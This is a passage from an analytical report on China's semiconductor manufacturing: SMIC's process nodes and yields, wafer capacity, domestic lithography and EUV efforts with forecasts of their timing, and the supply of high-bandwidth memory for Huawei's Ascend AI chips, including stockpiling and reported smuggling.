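The N+4 and N+5 figures are SemiAnalysis's projections of what SMIC could do, and SMIC has announced neither process. N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning for two more wiring layers, whose pitches would have to shrink from 38 and 40 nm to about 36 and 35 nm. Ahmad and Wagner expect the move to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which would relieve crowding on the front but require several new manufacturing steps.

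Epoch AI expects Huawei to use SMIC's N+4 process for the Ascend 970, an AI chip due in late 2028. TSMC plans to have a 1.6 nm-class process in production by then, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's.

Energy efficiency is a weaker point than density. In SemiAnalysis's tests, Apple's low-power processor core was 20% faster at integer work on 1 watt than the Kirin 9030's fastest core was on 4.5 watts, so it did more than five times as much work per unit of energy. That comparison favors Apple because the Kirin core was running close to its top speed, where any core is less efficient. The main core of Apple's M1, a 2020 chip that TSMC made on a 5 nm process, is a fairer comparison, and it was 57% faster than Huawei's at a similar 4.5 watts. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the shortfall partly to SMIC's process and partly to Huawei's core design.

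### Yield and the size of the die

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI applied this model to the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor that SMIC makes on N+2, and assumed that 70% of the dies work. The defect density is then −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm², or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, larger dies do much worse:

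| Die | Area | Yield | Dies on a wafer | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | about 460 | about 320 |
| One of the two in Huawei's Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | about 143 | about 50 |
| One of the two in Huawei's Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | about 80 | about 14 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 mm² | 12% | about 65 | about 8 |

A wafer would therefore supply the dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Because each 950 contains 40% less logic silicon than a 910C, this amounts to about twice as much working silicon per wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise suggests that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

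The 70% figure is an assumption, and the model probably underestimates the share of AI chips that are usable. These chips contain many identical cores, so a designer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip.

Bank analysts have published more direct estimates but explain them poorly. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to reach a 30% yield on AI dies by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The article relied on a snippet of the bank's report shared on social media. If the 30% figure refers to 665 mm² dies, it implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, a 400 mm² die would yield 48%. A press report reposted on SemiWiki also gave a 30% yield, for SMIC's planned 5 nm process, and a forecast that SMIC would charge about 50% more than TSMC.

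SMIC's yields may also have fallen at first when it moved to N+3, which it uses to make the Ascend 950PR, the first version of the 950. Around the end of 2025, TrendForce still considered N+2 the most stable and highest-yielding advanced process in China.

### How long a wafer takes

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished 910C dies, and that packaging and assembly take another two. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* compares this eight-month total with about three months at TSMC, but the TSMC figure seems to cover only wafer processing. 3DTested gives TSMC 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm-class wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, or four to five months in total.

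Multipatterning probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, since TSMC's original 7 nm process didn't use EUV either and was still faster. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have fewer good lithography machines, or slower tools and less automation.

A long production cycle also slows process improvement. Engineers who change the process must wait about six months to see how the finished dies turn out, twice as long as at TSMC. New factory lines also take a long time to add to chip supply, because a wafer that SMIC starts in January becomes a finished AI chip in September.

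### How many wafers SMIC can start

SMIC does not publish its capacity for advanced chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative.

Newer figures are lower. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing unnamed sources, put China's total output of 7 and 5 nm-class chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The bank UBS estimated that China could start 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and below, and Tom's Hardware inferred in *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* that the 7 nm share must be considerably smaller.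 Nikkei counted output, whereas SemiAnalysis counted capacity, and new lines add to output only after a six-month production cycle. Even so, 45,000 looks too high for the end of 2025.

The banks disagree about AI chips as well. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Huawei's Ascend chips. At 80 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, that would be about 2 million working dies a year. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get only 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories that year.

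Even 20,000 wafers a month, at 50 working dies per wafer and two dies per chip, would be enough for about 6 million Ascend 950s a year, four times the number of Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Patel and colleagues therefore think that memory limits Huawei's output more than logic does. But the same lines also make Huawei's phone and server processors and its Chinese rivals' chips, so a smaller designer can run short if SMIC allocates it few wafers, even if the country as a whole has enough.

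Existing lines have little room to produce more. SMIC's factories ran at 97.3% of capacity across all nodes in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*.

Nikkei reported that China aims to raise its advanced output to 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. SMIC cannot meet the nearer target alone, so other factories would have to supply a large part of the increase. SMIC added about 50,000 wafers a month of 12-inch capacity in 2025 and expected to add about 40,000 in 2026, and those totals include capacity for much older chips.

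Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can now make 7 nm-class chips and expects to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's group, and Ahmad and Wagner say the government is making it do so. The licensing would weaken sanctions that target SMIC alone.

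In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that one plant for Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. Together they could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025). The ownership of the plants is unclear. Huawei denies planning its own factory, but Patel and colleagues believe that it owns and runs them. It is also uncertain whether the plants can make large AI dies, and 3DTested thought in 2025 that a Huawei factory was unlikely to be ready to do so.

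### Etching, deposition, inspection and design software

Multipatterning shifts much of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are stronger. According to Bernstein, an investment research firm, Naura sells the widest range of tools of any Chinese toolmaker. AMEC specialises in etching, and Hwatsing makes machines that polish wafers flat between layers. Domestic companies hold about a quarter of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools.

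That share is likely to grow. American Affairs expects that by 2028 every new factory in China will be able to run with half its tools made domestically, even without government support. But a production line with half its tools from China still stops if it loses the others, so the share can make a factory look more independent than it is. Chinese factories depend even more on foreign suppliers for lithography machines and photoresist.

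SMIC developed N+3 with machines bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, according to 3DTested. Chinese chipmakers have also stockpiled foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues report that these companies place rush orders in the months after the United States imposes a new control and before the Netherlands or Japan matches it, which sometimes never happens. They estimate that companies in Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei also backs SiCarrier, a toolmaker that copies foreign machines and has patented a way of making 5 nm chips with DUV.

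Inspection tools are harder to replace. Every extra exposure needs another check that it lines up with the pattern below to within a few nanometres. Epoch AI's list of the main suppliers of alignment and defect inspection for stacked chips includes KLA and Onto Innovation of the United States and Camtek of Israel, but no Chinese company.

Huawei cannot buy design software from the three big Western suppliers because it is on the Entity List. It has still designed several generations of phone processors for N+2 and N+3 using domestic tools.

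Weaker design software may still make those chips worse. Ahmad and Wagner found only one library of standard cells in the Kirin 9030, all with two fins per transistor. TSMC's N6 also offers a faster three-fin version, which designers use where speed matters most. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC probably offers less choice because it has fewer customers and Chinese design tools are limited. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic to make up for SMIC's lower density, and researchers at Peking University have built a prototype design tool for such chips.

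## China's attempts to build its own lithography machines

SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips on machines from ASML, which holds about 98.7% of the world market for immersion DUV lithography. Chinese companies have been trying to build their own since at least 2002. They now have working machines for older chips, a first batch of immersion machines for factories to test, and an EUV prototype that produces light but has not made chips. Lithography is still the weakest part of China's chip toolmaking industry. Domestic suppliers met 18% of Chinese demand for it in 2025, compared with more than 40% for etching and deposition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

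### What a scanner has to do

Engineers call these machines scanners because they sweep a narrow band of light across the wafer. A lens shrinks the image of the mask. Two moving platforms, called stages, carry the mask and the wafer past the light in step. Sensors locate the layer below and measure how flat the wafer is, so the stage can correct its position for each exposure.

Announcements usually give a machine's resolution, the finest line it can print. A factory also needs good overlay, throughput and uptime.

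Overlay is the error in aligning one layer of a chip with another. Tom's Hardware gives 2.5 nm for ASML's immersion machines, and Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"* gives 1.3 nm for the most advanced of them. A Chinese DUV machine that the government publicised in 2024 had an overlay of just under 8 nm. Some cuts in SMIC's N+3 process leave a margin of about 5 nm, so that machine could not make them reliably even if it could print fine enough lines.

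Throughput is the number of wafers a machine can process in an hour. ASML's fastest immersion machines manage 330, or one every 11 seconds. Each wafer takes at least 60 exposures, which leaves less than a fifth of a second for each one, including the move to the next position. Uptime is the share of the time that the machine works. Throughput and uptime together determine how much a factory can print:

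exposures per month = wafers per hour × hours in the month × uptime

A machine that processed 140 wafers an hour and ran 80% of the time would make about 80,000 exposures in a 720-hour month. Without EUV, a 7 nm-class wafer needs about 19 masks for its multipatterned layers, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). One such machine could therefore support at most about 4,200 wafers a month. A prototype that processed one wafer an hour and ran half the time could support fewer than 20, even if every exposure were perfect.

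Making a lithography machine reliable takes long runs of real wafers. When a die fails, engineers have to work out whether the machine or another manufacturing step caused the fault, and they can do that only in a factory whose other steps already work well.

### SMEE's dry machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, was founded in 2002 to build a 193 nm machine for a state research programme. It has done better with simpler dry machines, which have air instead of water between the lens and the wafer and use 365 nm (i-line) or 248 nm (krypton fluoride, or KrF) light. Even in i-line machines, its strongest field, SMEE has only about 4% of the world market, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

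In November 2026 SMEE showed a model of its newest dry platform at a trade fair in Shanghai. Global Times reported that, according to the company, its machines have helped leading Chinese logic and memory factories produce more than 10 million wafers and have run more than 92% of the time. This is the best available evidence that a Chinese scanner can work reliably in mass production, although it comes from the manufacturer. It is unclear whether SMEE counts finished wafers or each pass through a machine. If it counts passes, ten machines at 150 wafers an hour would reach 10 million in about ten months.

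SMEE concedes that its overlay and throughput still trail those of foreign competitors. In December 2025 it sold the government a KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm for about 110 million yuan ($16 million). TrendForce reported that the machine's model number, SSC800, had led to rumours that it was a 28 nm immersion machine, until Chinese trade media identified it as KrF. Advanced factories also use KrF and i-line machines for their coarsest layers, so SMEE can replace some imports there, but not the machines that print the dense layers of an AI chip.

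SMEE has had much less success at 193 nm. It built a prototype dry machine for 90 nm chips in 2011. Tom's Hardware says the resulting model was in mass production by 2025, but *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 analysis by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, found negligible sales. No factory is known to have used SMEE's planned 28 nm immersion machine, the SSA800. An SMEE shareholder announced in December 2023 that the machine was ready, then deleted the post.

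### Immersion machines from Shanghai Aishengna

A younger company, Yuliangsheng, overtook SMEE in immersion lithography. It was set up in 2022 and belongs to the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine that could print 28 nm chips in a single exposure. The newspaper compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from about 2008.

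On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. A day later Reuters, citing one unnamed person, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (Potkin (2026)). The state set up Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital, and the company has taken in engineers from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It reportedly plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first machines are for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

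ASML's shares fell by more than 7% on the news, although it ships about 130 immersion machines a year. The term "mass production" overstates the plan, because factories will use the five machines for testing, not volume output. Aishengna has not shown a machine in public or disclosed its throughput or overlay.

According to Tom's Hardware, many of the machines' critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited output in 2026 to about five machines. James, writing a few days earlier, considered the share of Japanese parts unknown. If Tom's Hardware is right, Japan could slow the plan for 2027 by restricting exports of these components.

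Twenty machines, each processing 140 wafers an hour with 80% uptime, could support up to about 85,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, more than four times what Nikkei estimated China was producing in early 2026. The real limit would be lower because the less dense layers also need immersion exposures. But the first machines will probably fall far short of that performance at 7 nm. Tom's Hardware expects that printing chips below 10 nm would require redesigned scanners and several more years of development.

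Chinese factories have so far preferred ASML's machines wherever they could get them. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had dared to use a domestic scanner. That is changing, partly because the government now requires new factory capacity to use at least half domestic equipment. Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) points out that domestic production would also give Chinese factories another source of machines if Western governments further restricted sales or repairs, as the MATCH Act would.

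### Photoresist, lasers and lenses

A domestic scanner cannot print a wafer without photoresist. Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the resist that immersion machines use, according to James. Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm) hold 72.5% of the wider market for 193 nm resists.

China has difficulty getting chip factories to use domestic photoresist in volume. Nata Opto-electronic, a Chinese chemicals company, built a production line for 25 tonnes a year, expanded it to 50 and passed a customer's tests in December 2020, but it still sells little. A factory tunes its exposure settings to a particular resist, so changing supplier means repeating much of that work and risking lower yields. Xuzhou B&C, another Chinese supplier, advertises immersion resists for 45 to 28 nm chips that could also work at 14 nm. Its chairman expects mass production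 of China's most advanced resists to take another five years.

Several other parts have few suppliers:

| Part | Leading suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Coating and developing machine, which works in tandem with the scanner | Tokyo Electron, with about 90% of the market | Kingsemi, at 28 nm and aiming for 14 nm |
| 193 nm laser | Cymer (owned by ASML), Gigaphoton and Coherent, with more than 80% together | RSLaser, with a prototype for 90 and 65 nm machines |
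| Projection lens | Carl Zeiss, ASML's only supplier | Research institutes and smaller firms, with no known equal to Zeiss |

RSLaser's prototype laser is for older machines than Aishengna's, so the laser may be one of the parts Aishengna imports. A photoresist shortage would affect China's existing ASML machines as well as Chinese-made ones, so Japanese resist makers have as much power over Chinese chipmaking as a lithography company does. Chinese factories can stockpile some resist, but it degrades in storage, unlike a scanner.

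### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

EUV machines need a different design because air and glass absorb EUV light. In ASML's machines, a carbon dioxide laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light (TrendForce, 2025). A curved mirror called the collector focuses this light at the intermediate focus, the point where it enters the rest of the machine. More mirrors carry it through a vacuum to the mask and then to the wafer. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of EUV light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections, and a machine with a weak source is very slow.

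In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished building a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype, which nearly fills a factory floor, could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. TrendForce reported the same status in September 2026. Former ASML engineers helped build the machine, using parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at online auctions (Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). Huawei coordinates the project, which reportedly involves more than 3,000 researchers.

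The mirrors are probably the hardest part to copy. Poor mirrors waste light and blur the pattern, and Carl Zeiss takes months to make and align each set for ASML. An institute in Changchun fed EUV light into a working optical system in early 2025, but one of Reuters' sources said its optics were several steps behind Zeiss's in precision.

The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to the Reuters report reposted on SemiWiki. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is detailed and covers the project's failures as well as its successes.

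### Langdao Silex's 15-watt light source

Several Chinese groups are working on more powerful EUV sources. Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads a team whose source converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with about 5.5% for a commercially viable source. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology makes plasma with an electrical discharge instead of relying on a laser alone and has reached about 100 watts. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's production sources at about 600 watts. The discharge method is cheaper and more compact but has been less stable at high power, according to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025).

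In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup from Tsinghua University, exhibited a prototype EUV light source that it rates at more than 15 watts. The company expects commercial production to take another three to five years (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). It also claims 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% domestic components, but does not say whether the 90% is by number of parts or by value. Visitors could not check these claims because the company did not switch the source on (The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*).

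ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, when factories began to use EUV in volume. Its earlier sources of 125 to 150 watts were too weak for volume production. With a 15-watt source, each exposure would take about 17 times as long as with a 250-watt source.

The real gap is probably larger, because the two companies seem to measure power in different places. ASML measures it at the intermediate focus, after the collector has lost some of the light. Langdao has not shown a complete collector, so Tom's Hardware thinks it measured the light at the plasma. Langdao's other figures support this, since a 1,000-watt laser with a conversion efficiency above 2% gives about 20 watts at the plasma. For 15 watts to reach the intermediate focus, the collector would have to deliver three quarters of the light, which is more than a mirror of this kind can deliver. If the 15 watts were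 measured at the plasma and the collector delivered a third of them, the machine would receive 5 watts, a fiftieth of ASML's 2018 level.

Chinese researchers are also trying other ways to make fine patterns. A Tsinghua project would generate EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, but it is still academic research. In 2025, Hangzhou's city government announced an electron-beam machine that draws lines 8 nm wide. The machine draws the pattern point by point instead of projecting it all at once, so CSIS considers it too slow for volume production.

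Announcements like these tend to make progress look faster than it is. CSIS points out that local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's money and attention, which gives them an incentive to report good news. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks that China may also want to persuade the United States that its export controls are futile (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). The Shenzhen prototype is a partial exception, since it was kept secret and the government did not announce it.

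### A forecast from ASML's history

AI Futures Project published the most explicit forecast of when China will catch up. It forecasts when China will commercially produce 7 nm chips at large scale with Chinese immersion machines, and when it will do the same for 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines. The forecasters measured how long each step took ASML or the wider industry and added that time to a Chinese starting date.

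They did this in two ways. The industry-level method starts when China began to work on the technology. The product-level method starts from the best Chinese machine and asks how long ASML took to get from a similar machine to the milestone. For immersion DUV, they judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 test machine to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML launched the NXT:1980Di, which can print 7 nm chips, in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018:

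early estimate: 2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033

late estimate: 2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036

The other estimates follow the same pattern:

| Milestone | Method | Precedent | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips with immersion DUV | Industry | 1988 to 2018, 30 years | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| | Industry | 1991 to 2018, 27 years | 2011, SMEE's first KrF machine | 2038 |
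| | Product | 2007 to 2015, 8 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng's test machine | 2033 |
| | Product | 2007 to 2018, 11 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng's test machine | 2036 |
| 5 nm chips with EUV | Industry | 1997 to 2020, 23 years | 2015, Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| | Industry | 1997 to 2020, 23 years | 2021, Huawei's efforts begin in earnest | 2044 |
| | Product | 2008 to 2020, 12 years | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
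| | Product | 2006 to 2020, 14 years | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

The forecasts centre on about 2035 for DUV and run towards 2040 for EUV. They depend heavily on the choice of dates and on the history of one company, ASML. IO+ dates ASML's first EUV demonstration to 2001 and its commercial machines to 2019. If the Shenzhen prototype matches the 2001 machine, the same method gives 2043 for commercial Chinese EUV machines.

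Aishengna's first deliveries, reported a month later, do not contradict AI Futures Project's DUV forecast, which was for commercial 7 nm production rather than the first sale of a machine. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless presented them as a refutation. AI Futures Project had also expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine similar to ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009 by 2027. If Aishengna's machines reached that level in 2026, the product-level estimate moves forward by one year, to between 2032 and 2035.

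### Reasons to expect an earlier or later date

AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point and lists reasons to adjust them. China knows which approach works, so its engineers can skip xenon, which ASML tried as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin. They can also take apart the DUV machines China already owns, and Chinese hackers have broken into ASML's systems several times.

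Hiring ASML's staff may matter most. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seven industry experts ranked skilled people as China's most important shortage in chipmaking equipment. People in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that building the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. According to IO+, such recruits received signing bonuses of up to 5 million yuan (about €700,000).

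China's government can also pay for work that no company would fund. The third phase of its main chip investment fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is among its priorities. ASML's suppliers had to be convinced that EUV would make money, whereas Chinese suppliers know that the state wants the machines. AI could help with the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine and with simulations that replace some experiments, but engineers still have to test materials and mirrors physically. AI Futures Project considers the size of AI's effect one of the largest uncertainties.

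Other considerations point to a later date. ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and the German company Trumpf for lasers, both already among the best in the world, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university projects. China has barely begun work on EUV photoresist. One weak component can delay the whole machine, even if China succeeds in light sources. ASML also developed EUV with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which invested in the company and tested its machines. SMIC has less experience than these chipmakers, and export controls on etching and inspection tools limit the production lines on which it could test an EUV machine.

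Knowing which path works and hiring engineers help China most with building a prototype. They help less with the later years of factory testing, which took up much of ASML's time. But SMIC and CXMT now have strong reasons to take part in that testing, because they cannot freely buy ASML's best machines. Chinese factories' reluctance to test domestic machines is therefore a weaker reason to expect a late date than it was a few years ago.

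### Why the forecasts differ

Published forecasts for Chinese EUV machines range from 2028 to the 2040s. The forecasting site Metaculus has shown a crowd estimate of April 2028 for its question *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), but a single prototype might meet the question's requirement of a "fully functional" machine. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so Patel could be right even if Chinese EUV production began in the 2040s.

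The bank UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years of September 2026 and considers EUV machines unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In 2024, ASML's chief executive estimated that China was 10 to 15 years behind. ASML has an interest in telling investors that China is far behind, but also in telling governments that export controls will help China catch up.

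The Chinese government's 2028 goal for EUV is also an early-stage one: to produce working chips on a prototype. In early 2026 the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies and a group of academics proposed a trial run of an entirely domestic 7 nm production line as a national goal. They also wanted China to work out how to assemble a complete EUV machine by the end of the current five-year plan in 2030, according to an article posted on SemiWiki. They described China's toolmakers as small, fragmented and weak, so the proposal reads more as a call for action than as a prediction.

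| Forecast or target | What counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| Metaculus crowd | A fully functional Chinese EUV machine | April 2028 |
| Patel | Fully domestic DUV and pre-commercial EUV machines | 2030 |
| Chip executives and academics | Trial run of a domestic 7 nm line | By 2030 |
| UBS | Volume production of immersion machines | 2028 to 2031 |
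| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese DUV | 2032 to 2038 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV | 2037 to 2044 |

Most of these dates are compatible. China could make its first chip with an EUV prototype in 2029 or 2030 and still not reach commercial production until about 2040, since ASML took more than a decade to get from the first stage to the second. UBS's date for DUV is earlier partly because a factory can use an immersion machine for 28 nm chips long before the machine is good enough for 7 nm.

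RAND, an American research organisation, tried to remove this ambiguity by asking a crowd of forecasters about precisely defined milestones. In late 2024 they gave a 37% chance that a Chinese organisation would produce immersion machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026, excluding prototypes (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024)). As far as anyone outside China knows, no organisation did. The same forecasters gave a 45% chance that a Chinese organisation would produce an EUV machine capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030 (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024)).

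RAND put the same questions to a panel of experts and compared their forecasts with the crowd's in *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026). The panel was slightly more accurate, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026). Only the DUV deadline had passed by then, so this is weak evidence about which group to trust on EUV.

The crowd's EUV forecast is hard to reconcile with AI Futures Project's, even after allowing for their different milestones. ASML shipped its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, nine to eleven years after the demonstration machines that AI Futures Project compares with the Shenzhen prototype. Adding the same interval to the prototype's date would put RAND's milestone between 2034 and 2036. That is about three years before the product-level dates for 5 nm production and at least four years after the crowd's deadline. The remaining gap reflects a disagreement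 about how much faster than ASML China can move. The first evidence on DUV will come in 2027, when SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT should have test results from Aishengna's machines and Aishengna is due to deliver 20 more.

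## High-bandwidth memory and the limit it sets on Chinese AI chips

Lithography limits the quality of Chinese logic dies, and many analysts think the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many of those dies become AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will carry Chinese-made HBM. The others will use slower memory, smuggled HBM, or foreign HBM bought before the United States restricted it.

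### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM starts as wafers of DRAM. Turning them into stacks takes several more steps:

1. Etching tools cut deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and other tools fill them with copper. These vertical connections are called through-silicon vias (TSVs).
2. The factory glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds down its back until only tens of micrometres of silicon remain and the copper shows.
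3. It adds tiny solder bumps, which will join each die to its neighbours.
4. It tests the dies, cuts up the wafer and discards the failures.
5. Bonding machines stack 8 or 12 good dies on a base die that holds control circuits, aligning each to within a few micrometres. The factory then tests the finished stack.

The vias take up space. SK Hynix's HBM3 die stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary DRAM die, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). A wafer of HBM therefore holds about half as much data even if every die works.

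Power and signals for the upper dies pass through the lower ones, and a factory cannot swap out a die once it has bonded the stack. One cracked die or failed joint can therefore waste all the good dies around it. If each bonding step succeeds equally often, then:

stack yield = (yield of one bonding step)^(number of dies)

If each stacking step succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of 8-die stacks and 89% of 12-die stacks work. At 95%, the figures fall to 66% and 54%. Taller stacks do worse than this calculation predicts, because small tilts that are harmless in a few layers add up.

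The Chinese memory maker CXMT has trouble both making the dies and stacking them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of its HBM3 dies pass their tests and that 70% of its 8-die stacks then survive, so about 25% of the dies end up in working stacks. If CXMT's dies were as dense as SK Hynix's, a wafer would hold about 640 dies of 16 gigabits each, enough for 80 stacks, and CXMT would get about 20 good stacks from it.

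### Why memory speed limits text generation

During decode, the stage that generates text, a chip rereads the model's weights and its users' conversation data for every new token. Suppose a model with 67 gigabytes of weights serves 100 users whose conversations take up half a gigabyte each. Each step reads 117 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second, takes about 29 milliseconds to read that much and about 13 to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units sit idle more than half the time, and doubling the speed of the logic die would barely help.

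Models that reason at length or work as agents worsen the problem because their contexts often run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Traditional training does more arithmetic for each byte it moves, so memory speed limits it less. But developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Much of that work is generating text, so slow memory also slows part of training.

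### The stockpile of foreign stacks

Chinese companies began stockpiling HBM in early 2024, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, so it had plenty left to sell.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks directly to China. Seven million of them went in the four weeks between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced its HBM rule, and 31 December, when companies had to comply. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to about 13 million. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found Samsung and SK Hynix parts when it took apart several samples of the Ascend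 910C. These teardowns support the estimate's account of where the memory came from, but not of how much was shipped.

A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million chips if none went to waste. Epoch AI worked out how much remained at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its chips survived packaging. It also estimated that Huawei had already made 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C:

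Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks, or 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 chips

Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks memory smuggled in during 2025 was enough for another 150,000 chips, and it models the stockpile as running out in 2026. The amount left depends on the share of stacks Huawei is assumed to have received, with enough for only 150,000 chips at 70% and 410,000 at 90%.

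### Smuggled memory

The December 2024 rule restricts HBM sold on its own. When HBM comes in the same package as a processor, the rule generally judges the package by the processor's performance. Smugglers therefore attach Samsung or SK Hynix stacks to cheap, unwanted processors and ship them to Hong Kong. Couriers then carry them to Shenzhen in their luggage. Workshops there melt the solder to remove the memory, though the heat cracks many stacks, and throw the processors away, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, which relays an investigation by The Information.

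The method is probably illegal. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, the exemption applies only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing", which hardly describes a package whose buyer discards the processor.

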